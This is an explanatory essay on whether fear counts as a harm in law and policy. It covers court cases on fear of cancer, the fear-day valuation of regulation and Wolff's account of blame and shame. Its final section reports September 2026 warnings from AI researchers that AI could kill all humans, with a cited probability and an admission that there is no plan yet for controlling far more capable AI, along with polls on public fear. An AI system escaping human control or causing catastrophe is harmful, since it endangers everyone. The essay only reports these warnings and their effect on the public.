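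Buckley argued that three years of exposure to asbestos dust was a physical impact. The Court replied that the earlier cases all involved a danger of sudden injury, such as a car crash, a gas explosion or a train that narrowly missed somebody. It held that touching or breathing a substance that might cause a disease decades later was not a physical impact.

The test therefore favours claims for sudden fright over claims for prolonged dread. The pedestrian who jumps clear of Maheshwari's reckless driver is in immediate danger, so she may have a claim for her shock. Buckley had no claim, although he faced years of worry about a danger that, on the highest estimate, would kill one in twenty people in his position. The research on waiting gives no reason to think that a few seconds of terror are worse than years of dread.

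Justices Ginsburg and Stevens thought contact with the dust was an impact. They agreed that Buckley should lose on this point, but only because he had no objective evidence of severe distress. He had kept working with the insulation when he could have transferred, he had kept smoking against medical advice, and his doctor had not sent him to a psychologist.

The Court also refused him a lump sum for check-ups. He wanted $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200, which is nearly three times the average settlement of $12,500 that one group of asbestos manufacturers had paid to people actually injured by asbestos. The majority left open the possibility of a more limited remedy. Ginsburg and Stevens would have let him claim for whatever tests a reasonable doctor would order because of his exposure to asbestos.

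### Fear attached to an injury

In *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003), six former railroad workers with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that causes coughing and shortness of breath, also sought damages for their fear of developing cancer. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the claim by five votes to four. Because the men had a physical injury, their fear could count as part of the pain and suffering that came with it, and they did not have to show that cancer was likely. The majority cited nineteenth-century cases in which people bitten by dogs won damages for their fear of rabies as well as for the wound.

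The men had reason to worry. Their expert testified that about one in ten people with asbestosis had died of mesothelioma, an agonising cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. But the majority also required each man to prove that his own fear was "genuine and serious", and it admitted that the evidence was "notably thin". One of the six had not mentioned any concern about cancer, and another was more afraid of being short of breath than of cancer. The jury had awarded each man between $770,000 and $1.2 million before deductions. Nobody can tell how much of this was for fear, because the railroad never asked the jury for a breakdown.

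Justice Kennedy, dissenting, argued that the injury had not caused the men's fear. Asbestosis does not cause cancer, he said; the two diseases tend to occur among the same workers. In his view, the men were afraid because doctors had told them the statistics, and Buckley had learned of his danger in much the same way. The majority answered that someone who injures another person must pay for distress caused by the conduct as well as by the injury. It added that an asbestosis sufferer has a painful daily reminder of what he breathed in.

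The reminder may well make the fear worse. But these men had more to fear than Buckley mainly because their risk was higher, and the scarring mattered mostly as evidence of that. A healthy worker with the same one in ten chance of mesothelioma would have as much to dread but no claim.

Kennedy also pointed out that in most states a worker with asbestosis can sue again if he later develops cancer. He thought damages for mental anguish should wait until then. The majority objected that a man who dreads cancer for thirty years and never gets it would then receive nothing for his fear. This is Nozick's problem of uncompensated fear. Five justices treated such fear as a real loss, but only for people who were already ill.

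Justice Breyer would also have required that the fear significantly and detrimentally affect a person's ability to carry on with everyday life and work. This requirement resembles Feinberg's distinction between harms and passing hurts. The majority declined to rule on the requirement because nobody had argued the point.

### How likely must the disease be?

Ten years earlier, in *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co* (1993), the Supreme Court of California had applied a different test. Firestone made tyres near Salinas and sent toxic liquid waste to a landfill that prohibited it. In 1977 the plant's managers received a memorandum on how to dispose of the waste properly. But a production manager whose job was to make the plant more profitable was angry about the cost of proper disposal and stopped it. In 1984 Frank and Shirley Potter and their neighbours Joe and Linda Plescia, who lived beside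 the landfill, found benzene, vinyl chloride and other chemicals in their well water.

None of the four had cancer, and nobody could quantify their extra risk. The trial judge still awarded them $800,000 for a lifelong fear of cancer, along with other damages that included $2.6 million to punish Firestone.

The state's highest court rejected a rule, urged by manufacturers and insurers, that would have limited damages for fear to victims who also had a physical injury. It called that requirement "a hopelessly imprecise screening device" because it would allow claims by people with trivial injuries, bar claims by people whose fear was serious, and encourage claimants to exaggerate their headaches and nausea. Under the court's test, a person with no physical injury who sues for negligence must show that, according to reliable medical opinion, she will more likely than not develop cancer because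 of the exposure.

The court said that it would be "very hard pressed" to deny that someone with a 20% or 30% chance of cancer could reasonably fear it, but it refused such people compensation on grounds of public policy. Everyone takes in carcinogens, including natural ones in apples, coffee and carrots, so almost anyone could become a claimant. Liability insurance might become unaffordable. Patients might also sue whenever new evidence suggested that a drug was harmful, which could make medicines harder to get.

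The court was right to reject a simpler rule that would have compensated anyone whose risk had risen significantly. An exposure that doubles a risk of 1 in 100,000 raises it to only 2 in 100,000. This is a good reason to require some minimum chance of illness, but it does not explain why the minimum should be above 50%. If ten people each have a 30% chance of cancer, about three of them will get it, and all ten may spend decades in dread without being able to claim for it. Someone with a 51% chance could claim in full. If fear responds as weakly to probability as the experiments with electric shocks suggest, she may not be suffering any more than they are.

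In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co*, the court made an exception for cases where the polluter acted with "oppression, fraud, or malice". The victim then need not show that cancer is more likely than not, but her fear must still be serious, genuine and reasonable. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported the decision as a setback for victims of pollution, who would now need strong evidence of either a substantial risk of disease or outrageous conduct. Justice George dissented in part because he thought that people whose water a company had carelessly contaminated should also be able to recover damages for their distress.

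The court allowed a healthy person to claim the cost of check-ups if medical experts testified that the exposure had made them necessary and that the proposed tests were reasonable. This was more generous than the U.S. Supreme Court's position four years later.

### Made ill by worry

The English cases raise the question of whether fear can itself become an injury. In *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co*, which the House of Lords decided in October 2007, the claimants had breathed asbestos because of their employers' negligence and had pleural plaques, which are patches of thickening on the membrane around the lungs. According to Pinsent Masons' *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)*, plaques do not normally cause symptoms and do not necessarily mean that a person will develop another asbestos-related condition. But they are a sign of exposure, so a patient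 who learns of them has a reason to worry about cancer.

People with plaques had been able to claim for twenty years. Insurance Law Monthly's *Pleural Plaques in the House of Lords* explains that the Lords ended this by distinguishing injury from damage. A plaque may be an injury, but it is too trivial to be damage, and without damage nobody can sue for negligence. Robert Stevens, summarising the Lords' judgment in *Johnston v NEI* for Oliphant (2007), adds that neither the risk of future disease nor anxiety about it is grounds for a claim. A claimant also cannot combine plaques, risk and anxiety to make one good claim.

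One of the men, John Grieves, had more than ordinary anxiety. Building, a trade magazine, reports that an x-ray revealed his plaques twenty years after his first exposure. When he heard the result, he developed anxiety and clinical depression, which led to irritable bowel syndrome. English law treats a recognised psychiatric illness as an injury, so he had the damage that the others lacked.

Grieves lost anyway, and Thompsons' *House of Lords rejects pleural plaques claim*, a law firm's account, gives two reasons. First, the risk of an asbestos-related disease would not make a person of "reasonable fortitude" mentally ill. Second, his case differed from *Page v Smith*, in which a man escaped unhurt from a car crash but became ill afterwards. That man won because the other driver could have foreseen that a crash might injure him physically. Grieves argued that his employer could likewise have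 foreseen a physical disease. The Lords replied that the crash had happened, whereas Grieves was ill from worrying about something that had not happened.

The fortitude test is hard for anyone in his position to pass. Even among the mothers near Three Mile Island, a group at unusually high risk, only about a third had serious distress that came back. If most people bear a danger without becoming ill, a court can treat those who do become ill as abnormally sensitive. Someone who worries as much as most people would has no illness to claim for, while someone whose worry makes her ill has reacted more strongly than the law expects. (Whether she is to blame for reacting that way is a different question.)

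The government decided not to reverse the ruling in England and Wales. Mondaq's *English House of Lords slams door on worried well claims* quotes a justice minister who told Parliament in January 2008 that doing so would change negligence law too "fundamentally". Scotland, however, passed an Act in 2009 that allows people with plaques to sue.

### The neighbours of the leaking plant

A court that followed any of these decisions would probably award the healthy neighbours of the leaking plant nothing for their fear. They had contact with a chemical that might make them ill years later, and that kind of contact did not entitle Buckley to damages for fear. The Californian threshold is about 500 times their 1 in 1,000 chance of illness. In England their anxiety would not count as damage, and a neighbour with clinical depression would have to show that a reasonably robust person might have become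 depressed on learning of such a small risk.

Suppose the leak also splashed one woman's arm and left a minor burn. If she could trace her fear of the fatal illness to the same leak, she might be able to claim for that fear under the reasoning that helped the workers with asbestosis. The man next door has the same risk and sleeps just as badly, but he could not claim because he wasn't burned.

Or suppose the managers knew the valves were failing and postponed the repairs to save money. In California that might amount to malice, and then the neighbours would not have to meet the threshold. They would still have to convince a judge that their years of fear over a 1 in 1,000 chance were reasonable. The court in *Potter* remarked that fear of a remote possibility might be unreasonable, so this exception might not help them.

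The man who paid for scans has a better chance of compensation. In California, he might recover their cost if doctors would recommend them to anyone who had been near the leak, but he would get nothing for the fear that sent him to the doctor.

### False claims, unlimited liability and money for the sick

The judges in Buckley's case worried that they could not tell serious distress from trivial or invented distress. They asked how a jury could assess someone's reaction to learning that his chance of dying of cancer had risen from 23% to 28%. Research on self-reports partly supports this worry, since even honest people can misjudge what is making them unhappy. But a physical injury does little to solve the problem, as the six men with asbestosis had hardly any proof that they were afraid, despite ample proof of their illness.

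Courts also put a value on pain, which only the sufferer can feel. Because fear is hard to prove, courts have good reason to ask for medical records, evidence from relatives or signs that a person's life has changed. That difficulty is a weaker reason to reject everyone without symptoms, since some of them have excellent evidence. A flat rule does save money on trials. If each of the 1,000 neighbours had a claim worth $5,000, hearing them one by one could easily cost more than the claims were worth.

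Liability could be enormous. The Supreme Court cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had come into contact with asbestos at work, and paying each of them $10,000 for fear would cost $210 billion. But if they were all badly frightened, the total would be high because the harm was great, and refusing to pay would leave them to bear the loss. The objection that liability would be unpredictable is more persuasive. A company can estimate how many people its chemicals might reach, but hardly how many of them will hear about it or how they will react. Liability for fear could also reward a company for keeping quiet about exposures.

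Justice Kennedy worried most that payments for fear would leave nothing for the sick. By then, asbestos claims had driven 57 companies into bankruptcy, and some of the cancers would not appear for decades. Suppose a company has $20 million left and pays $10,000 each to 2,000 workers who are afraid. If 40 of them later develop cancer, with claims of $500,000 each, the company will have nothing left to pay them, although the original $20 million would have covered their claims in full.

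It is hard to deny that the sick should come first when a company cannot pay everyone, but this argument only concerns the order of payment. A court could postpone claims for fear until it knew how many people were ill, and the Supreme Court itself cited Peter Schuck's article "The Worst Should Go First", about registries for deferring claims. The argument also does not apply to a company that can afford to pay both groups. Nobody fell ill after the leak, so money kept for the sick would not have been needed, although nobody could have been sure of that for years.

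The majority in Buckley's case admitted that it did not have answers to its questions about costs. It listed those questions to show why judges had been cautious. The courts' refusal to compensate people for fear is therefore weak evidence that fear is harmless.

### Should a regulator study fear before it acts?

Residents near Three Mile Island cited their fear to try to prevent a danger, not to seek compensation. When the owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, People Against Nuclear Energy argued that this would cause severe psychological distress and weaken the surrounding communities. A 1969 federal law required agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, and the group said the Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore had to consider the distress.

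An appeals court largely agreed. One judge dissented, objecting that people's fears would now count "no matter how scientifically ignorant and divorced from reality" they were (Cetient, *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. et al. v. People Against Nuclear Energy et al* (1983) unanimously reversed the decision. Everyone accepted that health could include psychological health, but the Court held that the law covered only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment. The Commission had already studied the low-level radiation, the extra fog from the cooling towers, the warm water entering the river and the possible accidents. The distress was less direct, because restarting the reactor would create a risk of an accident, the residents would perceive that risk, and the perception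 would distress them. The Court found this chain of causes too long for the statute because "a risk is, by definition, unrealized in the physical world." Justice Brennan added that distress caused by directly sensing a physical change would be different. Constant noise from a building site might be an example.

The ruling was about one statute, and the Court said it did not mean to belittle the residents' fears or deny that they might become ill. The Court's causal argument would be a poor one in ethics. The leak also caused the neighbours' fear indirectly, through a risk, a letter and their beliefs about both, but it still left them worse off.

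The practical argument is better. The Court doubted that agencies could distinguish people who were ill with fear from people who were upset because they disagreed with the decision, and thought such disagreements belonged in the political process. The later studies of mothers near the plant had this problem, because their measure of distress included hostility as well as anxiety. Still, the residents' prediction was partly correct, since the mothers' symptoms rose after the restart, most among those who were already vulnerable. A study beforehand might have helped the Commission identify the people who most needed support, even if it had then allowed the restart.

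### Frightening people on purpose

The law is much less tolerant of people who set out to frighten others. In England a person can commit an assault without touching anyone, by intentionally or recklessly making someone expect immediate unlawful force. Raising a fist may be enough. Threatening to kill someone, intending her to fear that the threat will be carried out, carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Someone who telephones a school to report a bomb, knowing that the report is false and intending people to believe it, can go to prison for up to seven years. None of these offences requires a physical injury or a diagnosed illness.

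Strictly speaking, they do not require fear either. A boxer who sees a drunk swing at him may expect the blow without fearing it, but the drunk has still assaulted him. A person who makes a death threat is guilty even if the victim laughs at it, and a hoaxer is guilty even if the school secretary recognises his voice and hangs up. By contrast, someone who sincerely mistakes a forgotten suitcase for a bomb may terrify hundreds of people without committing the hoax offence. Liability depends mainly on what the offender was trying to do or knew he was risking, and less on how much suffering he caused.

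For a threat to count as assault, the victim must also expect immediate force, a limit similar to the one in Buckley's case. In Nozick's example, a stranger tells a man that he may break the man's arm some time in the next month. The stranger has probably not committed assault, though he may have committed another offence. The month of waiting takes the case outside the definition, even though Nozick thought the wait was the main thing wrong with the arrangement.

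The law has good reason to treat deliberate frightening more harshly. Society loses nothing of value by forbidding bomb hoaxes, because the hoaxer has no legitimate purpose that requires frightening people. Railways, medicines and power stations also frighten some people, but banning everything that does so would deprive everyone of their benefits. Requiring intention also limits the number of possible defendants and makes liability predictable, since nobody threatens a neighbour by accident. Finally, a person who makes a threat uses someone's fear to get what he wants, whereas a company with a leaking plant would prefer that nobody were afraid.

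These reasons explain why the law forbids one kind of act and not the other, but they do not show that fear caused deliberately hurts more. A mother who lives near a reactor and lies awake for years may suffer far more than a teacher who stands in a car park for an hour after a hoax. If fear is a harm, the company's good intentions do not make it smaller. Those intentions affect whether the company deserves punishment, but whether it should pay compensation is a separate question.

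The line between deliberate fear and fear as a by-product is also less sharp than the criminal offences suggest. Firestone's manager wanted to save money and gained nothing from the fear of the people beside the landfill. The trial judge nevertheless found the company liable for inflicting distress intentionally. The Supreme Court of California required more. Firestone must either have aimed its conduct at the Potters and their neighbours or have known that they were there and drinking the water. It must also have known that they were substantially certain to suffer severe distress "upon discovery of the facts". Those last words seem to prevent a polluter from arguing that it expected to keep its secret and so meant to frighten nobody.

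## Can fear be counted and priced in public decisions?

A court usually deals with fear after someone has caused it, one claimant at a time. A regulator can ask in advance how much fear a new rule would prevent, and because it deals with whole populations, it does not have to decide whether any particular person is exaggerating. Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, pointed out that American agencies routinely count deaths, illnesses and injuries when they compare a rule's benefits with its costs, but almost never count fear. He found this puzzling because they regulate toxic dumps, food additives, radiation and other things that many people fear. Economists had neglected fear too, although they had priced wilderness, good visibility and the pleasure of hunting.

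### Fear-days

Agencies already have a method for valuing minor symptoms. To value cleaner air, they predict how many days of coughing, headache or nausea it would prevent and multiply each total by a price per day. Adler proposes to treat fear in the same way. His unit is the fear-day, which is one person in a state of fear for one day, and the calculation is simple:

value of the reduction in fear = (fear-days without the rule − fear-days with the rule) × price per fear-day

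The agency gives every fear-day the same standard price, whichever hazard people are afraid of. The price comes from contingent valuation, in which interviewers ask people how much they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as one less day of coughing. The agency then adds the value of the fear-days a rule prevents to the rule's other benefits.

Adler argues for counting and pricing fear because it makes people's lives worse, as headaches do. Someone who would count a day of nausea but not a day of dread has to explain the difference. Headaches are also invisible and reported only by the sufferer, and most coughs also do no lasting damage, so neither feature is a reason to leave fear out.

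In an invented example, 50,000 people live near a group of chemical works, and each spends 30 days a year afraid of an accident. A proposed safety rule would reduce this to 10 days and prevent 0.1 expected deaths a year, at an annual cost of $6 million. If the agency values preventing a death at $10 million, the reduction in deaths is worth $1 million a year. Counting only deaths, the rule therefore costs $5 million more than it is worth. The rule would also prevent a million days of fear a year. If the agency values preventing each of these at $10, the total benefit rises to $11 million, which exceeds the cost by $5 million.

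The rule would still break even if it prevented only 500,000 fear-days, or 10 per person, or if it prevented the full million and each was worth only $5. An agency unsure of its figures could therefore ask whether the rule is likely to prevent at least 10 fear-days per person, which is easier than estimating the exact number.

It is hard to predict how much a safety rule would reduce fear. If fear responds only weakly to probability, a rule that makes an industrial plant much safer may leave its neighbours almost as frightened as before. A survey taken before and after a similar rule took effect in another town would help, especially if it also covered a town where nothing had changed.

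A day of fear is also a crude unit. A woman who worries about the works for a minute over breakfast and a man who is too afraid to leave the house might each report one. An agency could price mild and severe days separately, but it would still be assuming that the harm from each day can be added up. Thirty consecutive days of fear for one person may do more harm than one day for each of 30 people, because the one person gets no rest.

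The example's two prices, $10 for a day of fear and $10 million for a life, also imply that sparing a million people one day of fear each is worth as much as saving one person's life. Many people would find this outrageous, but it sounds less so when the million days are described as about 2,700 years of fear, which is far longer than any life the rule could save. An agency that leaves fear out still makes the comparison, because it in effect prices a day of fear at zero.

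### Anxiety in the theory of choice

Adler proposes adding fear to a calculation that economists designed for other things. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy had already included fear in the theory of individual choice in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001).

Standard expected utility theory counts only how good or bad each outcome would be, weighted by its probability, and leaves out how a person feels while she waits. Caplin and Leahy's model has two periods. In the first, the person does not yet know what will happen in the second, and her beliefs about it put her in some mental state, such as anxiety. That state affects her utility directly, whatever happens later. A simplified version for a single danger is:

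U = −pL − A(p)

Here p is the probability of the bad outcome, L is how bad the outcome would be, and A(p) is how bad it is to live with that probability beforehand. Standard theory includes only the first term.

If someone's anxiety is always proportional to probability, at a × p, she will choose exactly as if she felt no anxiety but thought the outcome slightly worse, at L + a instead of L. The second term therefore helps explain people's choices only when anxiety does not rise in proportion to probability.

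A neighbour of the leaking plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of illness. If living with this chance causes her 20 units of anxiety, knowing she would fall ill would cause 1,000, and knowing she was safe would cause none, then a perfectly accurate test replaces her 20 units with a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 units, an average of one unit. She should therefore take the test even if no treatment exists. In standard theory, the test would be worthless to her unless the result might change what she did.

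A man with a 50% chance of having inherited a fatal disease may be in the opposite position. If uncertainty causes him 300 units of anxiety, and bad news would cause 1,000 and good news none, the test raises his expected anxiety from 300 units to 500. This gives him a reason to refuse it, though a good enough treatment would outweigh that reason. Standard theory does not easily explain why someone would turn down free and accurate information about his own health, but many people do, and they need not be confused.

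Caplin and Leahy also show that anxiety can make people's plans inconsistent over time. In January an investor may want to commit to safe bonds for the year because she would worry about shares. By December she no longer has months of worry ahead of her, and she may prefer to take the risk. They apply their theory mainly to financial markets, where such anxiety could help explain why shares have to offer much higher returns than bonds.

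None of this puts a price on a day of fear. But it does show that counting fear need not be a concession to irrationality, because a person can reason perfectly about probabilities and still dislike waiting in danger enough to pay to shorten the wait.

### Counting the same relief twice

The model also shows where an agency might count fear twice. If someone pays to reduce p, both terms fall, so her payment covers both the lower chance of the outcome and some relief from anxiety. Agencies derive the value of preventing a death partly from payments of this kind. If workers demand an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, economists infer a value of $10 million per death. But if $300 of that compensates the workers for worrying about the job, the value without fear is only $7 million, and an agency that uses $10 million and then adds fear-days counts some of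 the fear twice.

Double counting would matter little in the example. Correcting it reduces the value of the 0.1 expected deaths from $1 million to $700,000, and the total benefit from $11 million to $10.7 million. Even if the value of a life were entirely relief from fear, the agency would have overcounted by no more than $1 million, and the rule would still pass. Double counting matters more when a rule saves many lives. If the rule prevented 20 expected deaths and the same number of fear-days, the same correction would remove $60 million, six times the value of the fear.

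The interviews could cause a worse error. A woman asked what she would pay to avoid a day of fear about cancer may be thinking partly of avoiding cancer itself. If $8 of her $10 is for that, the million fear-days are worth only $2 million, the total benefit is $3 million, and the rule fails. Adler's comparison with minor symptoms suggests a remedy. An interviewer who wants to price a headache describes the headache, not the tumour it might be a sign of. Similarly, an interviewer pricing fear could ask people to imagine that the danger will be the same whatever they pay, and that they are buying only a calmer day. It is uncertain whether people can imagine this, and someone who manages to think of the fear as separate from the danger may already be less afraid.

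### Fear without danger

In the example, the rule would still have a benefit of $10 million even if the works were perfectly safe. Many people's first reaction is that a government should not spend money on a danger that does not exist.

The economist Paul Portney made this case hard to dismiss in *Trouble in Happyville* (1992). The residents of an imaginary town believe a natural substance in their water is giving them cancer, and each would gladly pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The world's best experts all think the substance is harmless. Portney asks what the official in charge should do.

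Adler's method has an advantage here over asking people what they would pay for the filter. A resident's $1,000 might consist of $800 for protection from a cancer that the water does not cause and $200 for peace of mind. The filter would give her only the peace of mind, and an agency that counted fear-days would include only that $200. It could count the residents' misery without accepting the false belief that causes it.

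This reply seems right about the harm, but it does not settle what the government should spend, because the money has other uses. If a vaccination programme could save a life for every $2 million, the $6 million for the safety rule could save three people there. A standard price for fear also directs money towards people who are easily frightened. Suppose the agency can afford to protect only one of two towns, each with 50,000 residents. In the calm town, a rule would prevent one expected death and one fear-day per person, for a benefit of $10.5 million. In the nervous town, it would prevent 0.1 expected deaths and 20 fear-days per person, for a benefit of $11 million. The agency would choose the nervous town, although the rule would prevent ten times as many expected deaths in the calm one.

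The philosopher Jonathan Wolff points out in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006) that some people are neurotic and others oblivious, so a policy of minimising total fear may have to deal with one group's small perceived risks before another group's larger ones. Headaches raise a milder version of this problem, since polluted air affects some people more than others. But favouring people with sensitive lungs is less troubling, because the air really does harm them more.

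### Would information be cheaper?

If the fear is unfounded, explaining the facts to people seems better than building a filter they do not need. It would respect their ability to understand their own situation, and printing leaflets costs little.

Fear-days make it possible to compare the two. A campaign that cost $500,000 and reduced the neighbours' fear from 30 days to 12 would prevent 900,000 fear-days, worth $9 million, for a net gain of $8.5 million. The safety rule's net gain is $5 million. After a successful campaign, the rule could remove at most two more days of fear per person, worth $1 million, and prevent $1 million worth of deaths, which would not justify its $6 million cost. The objection therefore supports trying information first, but fear should still be included in the calculation, because without a value for fear the campaign would appear to have no benefit.

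Campaigns may not work this well. Wolff thinks they rarely do more than a little good, because people distrust scientists, companies, the government and the press, which leaves nobody who could reassure them. He suggests that the cheapest way to calm people may be to spend heavily on "almost useless safety devices". He wonders, for example, whether a life-jacket or its whistle has saved anyone on an ordinary commercial flight in recent times.

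Wolff offers this as a possibility, not a finding. If the campaign in the example removed only one or two days of fear, it would still be cheap, but the rule would again be the better choice. A leaflet could even backfire by reminding people of a danger they had stopped thinking about. False reassurance is a bad choice even when it works, because people who later discover it was false have one more reason not to believe the next announcement.

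A useless device also differs somewhat from a useful one that people value too highly. The whistle calms passengers only as long as they believe it might save them, so an official who installs it purely to comfort them relies on their not knowing that it is useless. The filter in Happyville at least does what residents asked for by removing the substance, even though the substance is harmless.

### Rewarding people who spread fear

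Once fear has a price, frightening people becomes a way of influencing policy. A pressure group that wants the safety rule could run advertisements that raise the neighbours' fear from 15 days a year to 30. If the rule left people with 10 days of fear, then without the advertisements it would prevent five days each, for a total benefit of $3.5 million, which is less than it costs. With the advertisements, the total benefit would be $11 million. A company that sells safety equipment, or wants a competitor's plant closed, would have the same incentive.

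The comparison with headaches is weakest here, because an advertisement can't give 50,000 people a headache, but it can frighten them. An agency could discourage campaigners from stoking fear to influence a rule by measuring fear before it announces that it is considering one, or by using fear levels from places the campaign did not reach. But neither method distinguishes manipulation from honest warning. A campaigner who reveals that the works have been hiding accidents deserves no blame, yet will also raise the number of fear-days.

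A rule that ignored fear would also harm people, because those frightened by a dishonest campaign suffer as much as anyone else. Adler's formula counts any change in fear-days, so it treats increases as costs and at least charges the campaign's cost to someone. If the agency required the works to put up warning signs, and the signs gave each of the 50,000 neighbours two extra days of fear a year, it would have to weigh $1 million of harm against the signs' benefits. By the same reasoning, the advertisements did $7.5 million of harm. The agency should not credit the pressure group for creating a problem worth solving, but the figure would be relevant if the agency wanted to stop misleading advertising.

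The incentive also runs the other way. If an agency gives no weight to fear, a company can frighten its neighbours for nothing.

### Blame and shame

Even a perfect price for fear might not explain why people demand protection. Wolff's main example is the British railways. In the early 2000s, British safety regulators valued preventing a death at a little over £1 million, but the railways had spent about £585 million on equipment to make collisions less likely when a train passes a red light. That came to between £5 million and £20 million for each life saved. Train accidents killed about six passengers a year, compared with about 3,500 people killed on the roads. Critics concluded that the spending was irrational because the same money would have saved many more people on the roads.

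Wolff replies that this follows only if the sole purpose of safety policy is to save lives. If another purpose is to make people feel safe, the critics must count that benefit too. The equipment would save between 29 and 117 lives, valued at roughly £1 million each, which leaves about £500 million of its cost unjustified. Preventing 50 million fear-days, at £10 each, would make up the difference. That is 50 days for each of a million regular passengers over the equipment's lifetime, which is high but possible.

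Yet Wolff doubts that fear is people's only motive. He compares two equally deadly train crashes, one caused by badly maintained track and the other by a car that bursts a tyre, skids through a fence and lands on the line. He sees no reason to expect people to think one kind of crash more likely or to fear it more. But they will blame the railway for the first and may even sympathise with it over the second.

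Standard risk analysis considers only how bad a danger's outcome is and how probable it is. Wolff adds the danger's cause and calls these three the primary variables. Fear, blame and shame are secondary variables because they are reactions to the primary ones. Fear usually responds to the size and likelihood of the harm. Blame usually responds to the cause, but a death toll or the thought that something happens too often can also outrage people.

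The cause of a risk might matter to policy even when the harm is the same. A house fire may start because a rat gnaws through a wire, an electrician does careless work, or an arsonist pours petrol through the letterbox, and the victims die equally horribly in each case. A government that cared only about saving lives would spend its money wherever it prevented the most deaths, but many people would want it to deal with the arsonists first. Wolff suggests two reasons. People find malice outrageous, and they cannot put a probability on what a malicious person will do next, so stopping him removes uncertainty as well as danger. The second reason could also apply to sharks in shallow water, even though nobody blames them.

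Shame requires people to identify in some way with those responsible. After a rail crash, Wolff says, citizens may be ashamed to live in a modern country where such things can happen. Companies and regulators want to avoid the same embarrassment, and each would prefer the next accident to happen in someone else's area. They may therefore spend more on safety in their own area than the danger warrants, even if the money would save more lives elsewhere.

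Counting fear-days leaves all this out. A leak due to skipped maintenance would cause about as many fear-days as one due to an earthquake, but the neighbours would object to it far more. People can also be outraged by a danger they do not face. A woman 300 miles away may be furious about the skipped maintenance without being afraid, and Adler's total would not include her anger.

It would be a mistake to price outrage too and add outrage-days to fear-days. Fear is bad for the frightened person, so she gains if it goes away for almost any reason. An outraged person believes the company did wrong, and her complaint is about its conduct, not her own state of mind. If a sedative calmed her, the company would still have skipped the maintenance. Answering her complaint means finding out whether she is right and, if so, punishing the managers or making them repair the valves. Pricing her anger would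 also let any large, indignant public outweigh a small group in real danger.

Wolff takes no view on how much weight policy should give to blame and shame, or even to fear. He wants an accurate description of what people object to before anyone decides which objections should count, and he allows that the right answer may be to save as many lives as possible and ignore the rest. So his argument does not refute Adler's, but it does limit what a price for fear could show. If a safety measure is too expensive even after the agency has counted fear, the public may still have a reason for demanding it.

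### What governments do now

No government appears to use a standard price per fear-day. The closest official practice Wolff describes is that of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. In 2001 it valued preventing a death from cancer at twice the usual figure, reasoning that people would pay extra to avoid dying of cancer. The railway industry also gave more weight to each death in an accident that killed several people, so one crash with four deaths counted as significantly worse than four accidents with one death each.

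These adjustments partly account for dread, but they multiply the value of each death instead of counting days of fear. In the invented example, doubling that value would raise the benefit from $1 million to $2 million, still less than the rule's $6 million cost. If the danger were imaginary, there would be no deaths to value, so the residents' fear would add nothing to the calculated benefit, however severe it was.

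A broader British measure could in principle include fear. Treasury guidance from 2021 suggests valuing a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a ten-point scale for a year, at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, or about £36 a day. If a day of fear lowered someone's satisfaction by a third of a point, preventing it would be worth about £12. Officials could use this figure without asking people what they would pay to be less afraid, but they would still need to know how far fear lowers life satisfaction and how many days of fear a policy would prevent.

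## Have published estimates of AI catastrophe made people afraid?

Nobody has yet measured how much fear warnings about artificial intelligence cause, so nobody can put a price on it. Pollsters have often asked Americans about the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, but they usually ask how likely people think it is or how much it concerns them, and hardly ever whether it frightens them.

A catastrophe estimate is a published probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Researchers often call it their p(doom). They had been comparing estimates for years, mostly with one another, before one estimate became international news in September 2026.

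### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, in which an AI model learns from large amounts of data. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes his accusation that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

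Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend, replied the next day. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people.

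News reports presented the estimate differently. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported that the figure was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's, and that he thought the risk from existing models was low. The summary of Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, gave the chance as 10% "without proper safeguards". This is a different claim, because if there is a 50% chance that the safeguards will be inadequate, a 10% chance of extinction without them adds only 5 percentage points to the overall risk.

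According to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower progress, and the heads of several competing companies endorsed it. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and later called such fears a hoax.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, which ended on 20 September. In it, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The poll does not show how many of them had come across Hubinger's number.

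*How AI 'Could kill us all'*, a 13 September article in the consumer technology publication Tom's Guide, claimed that the week had "left millions of people worried about the future of human existence". Millions of people were worried by then, but many of them had been worried for years.

### Thinking extinction likely

In October 2025, almost a year before the warnings, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo. SmarterArticles reports that 53% of them thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) reports that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters the magazine polled from 29 May to 3 June thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction.

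Half of the pessimists probably did not change their minds in seven months. One survey sampled registered voters and the other sampled all adults, and their questions differed. Someone might think that AI will "destroy humanity" by ruining civilisation but leaving survivors, and so deny that extinction is likely.

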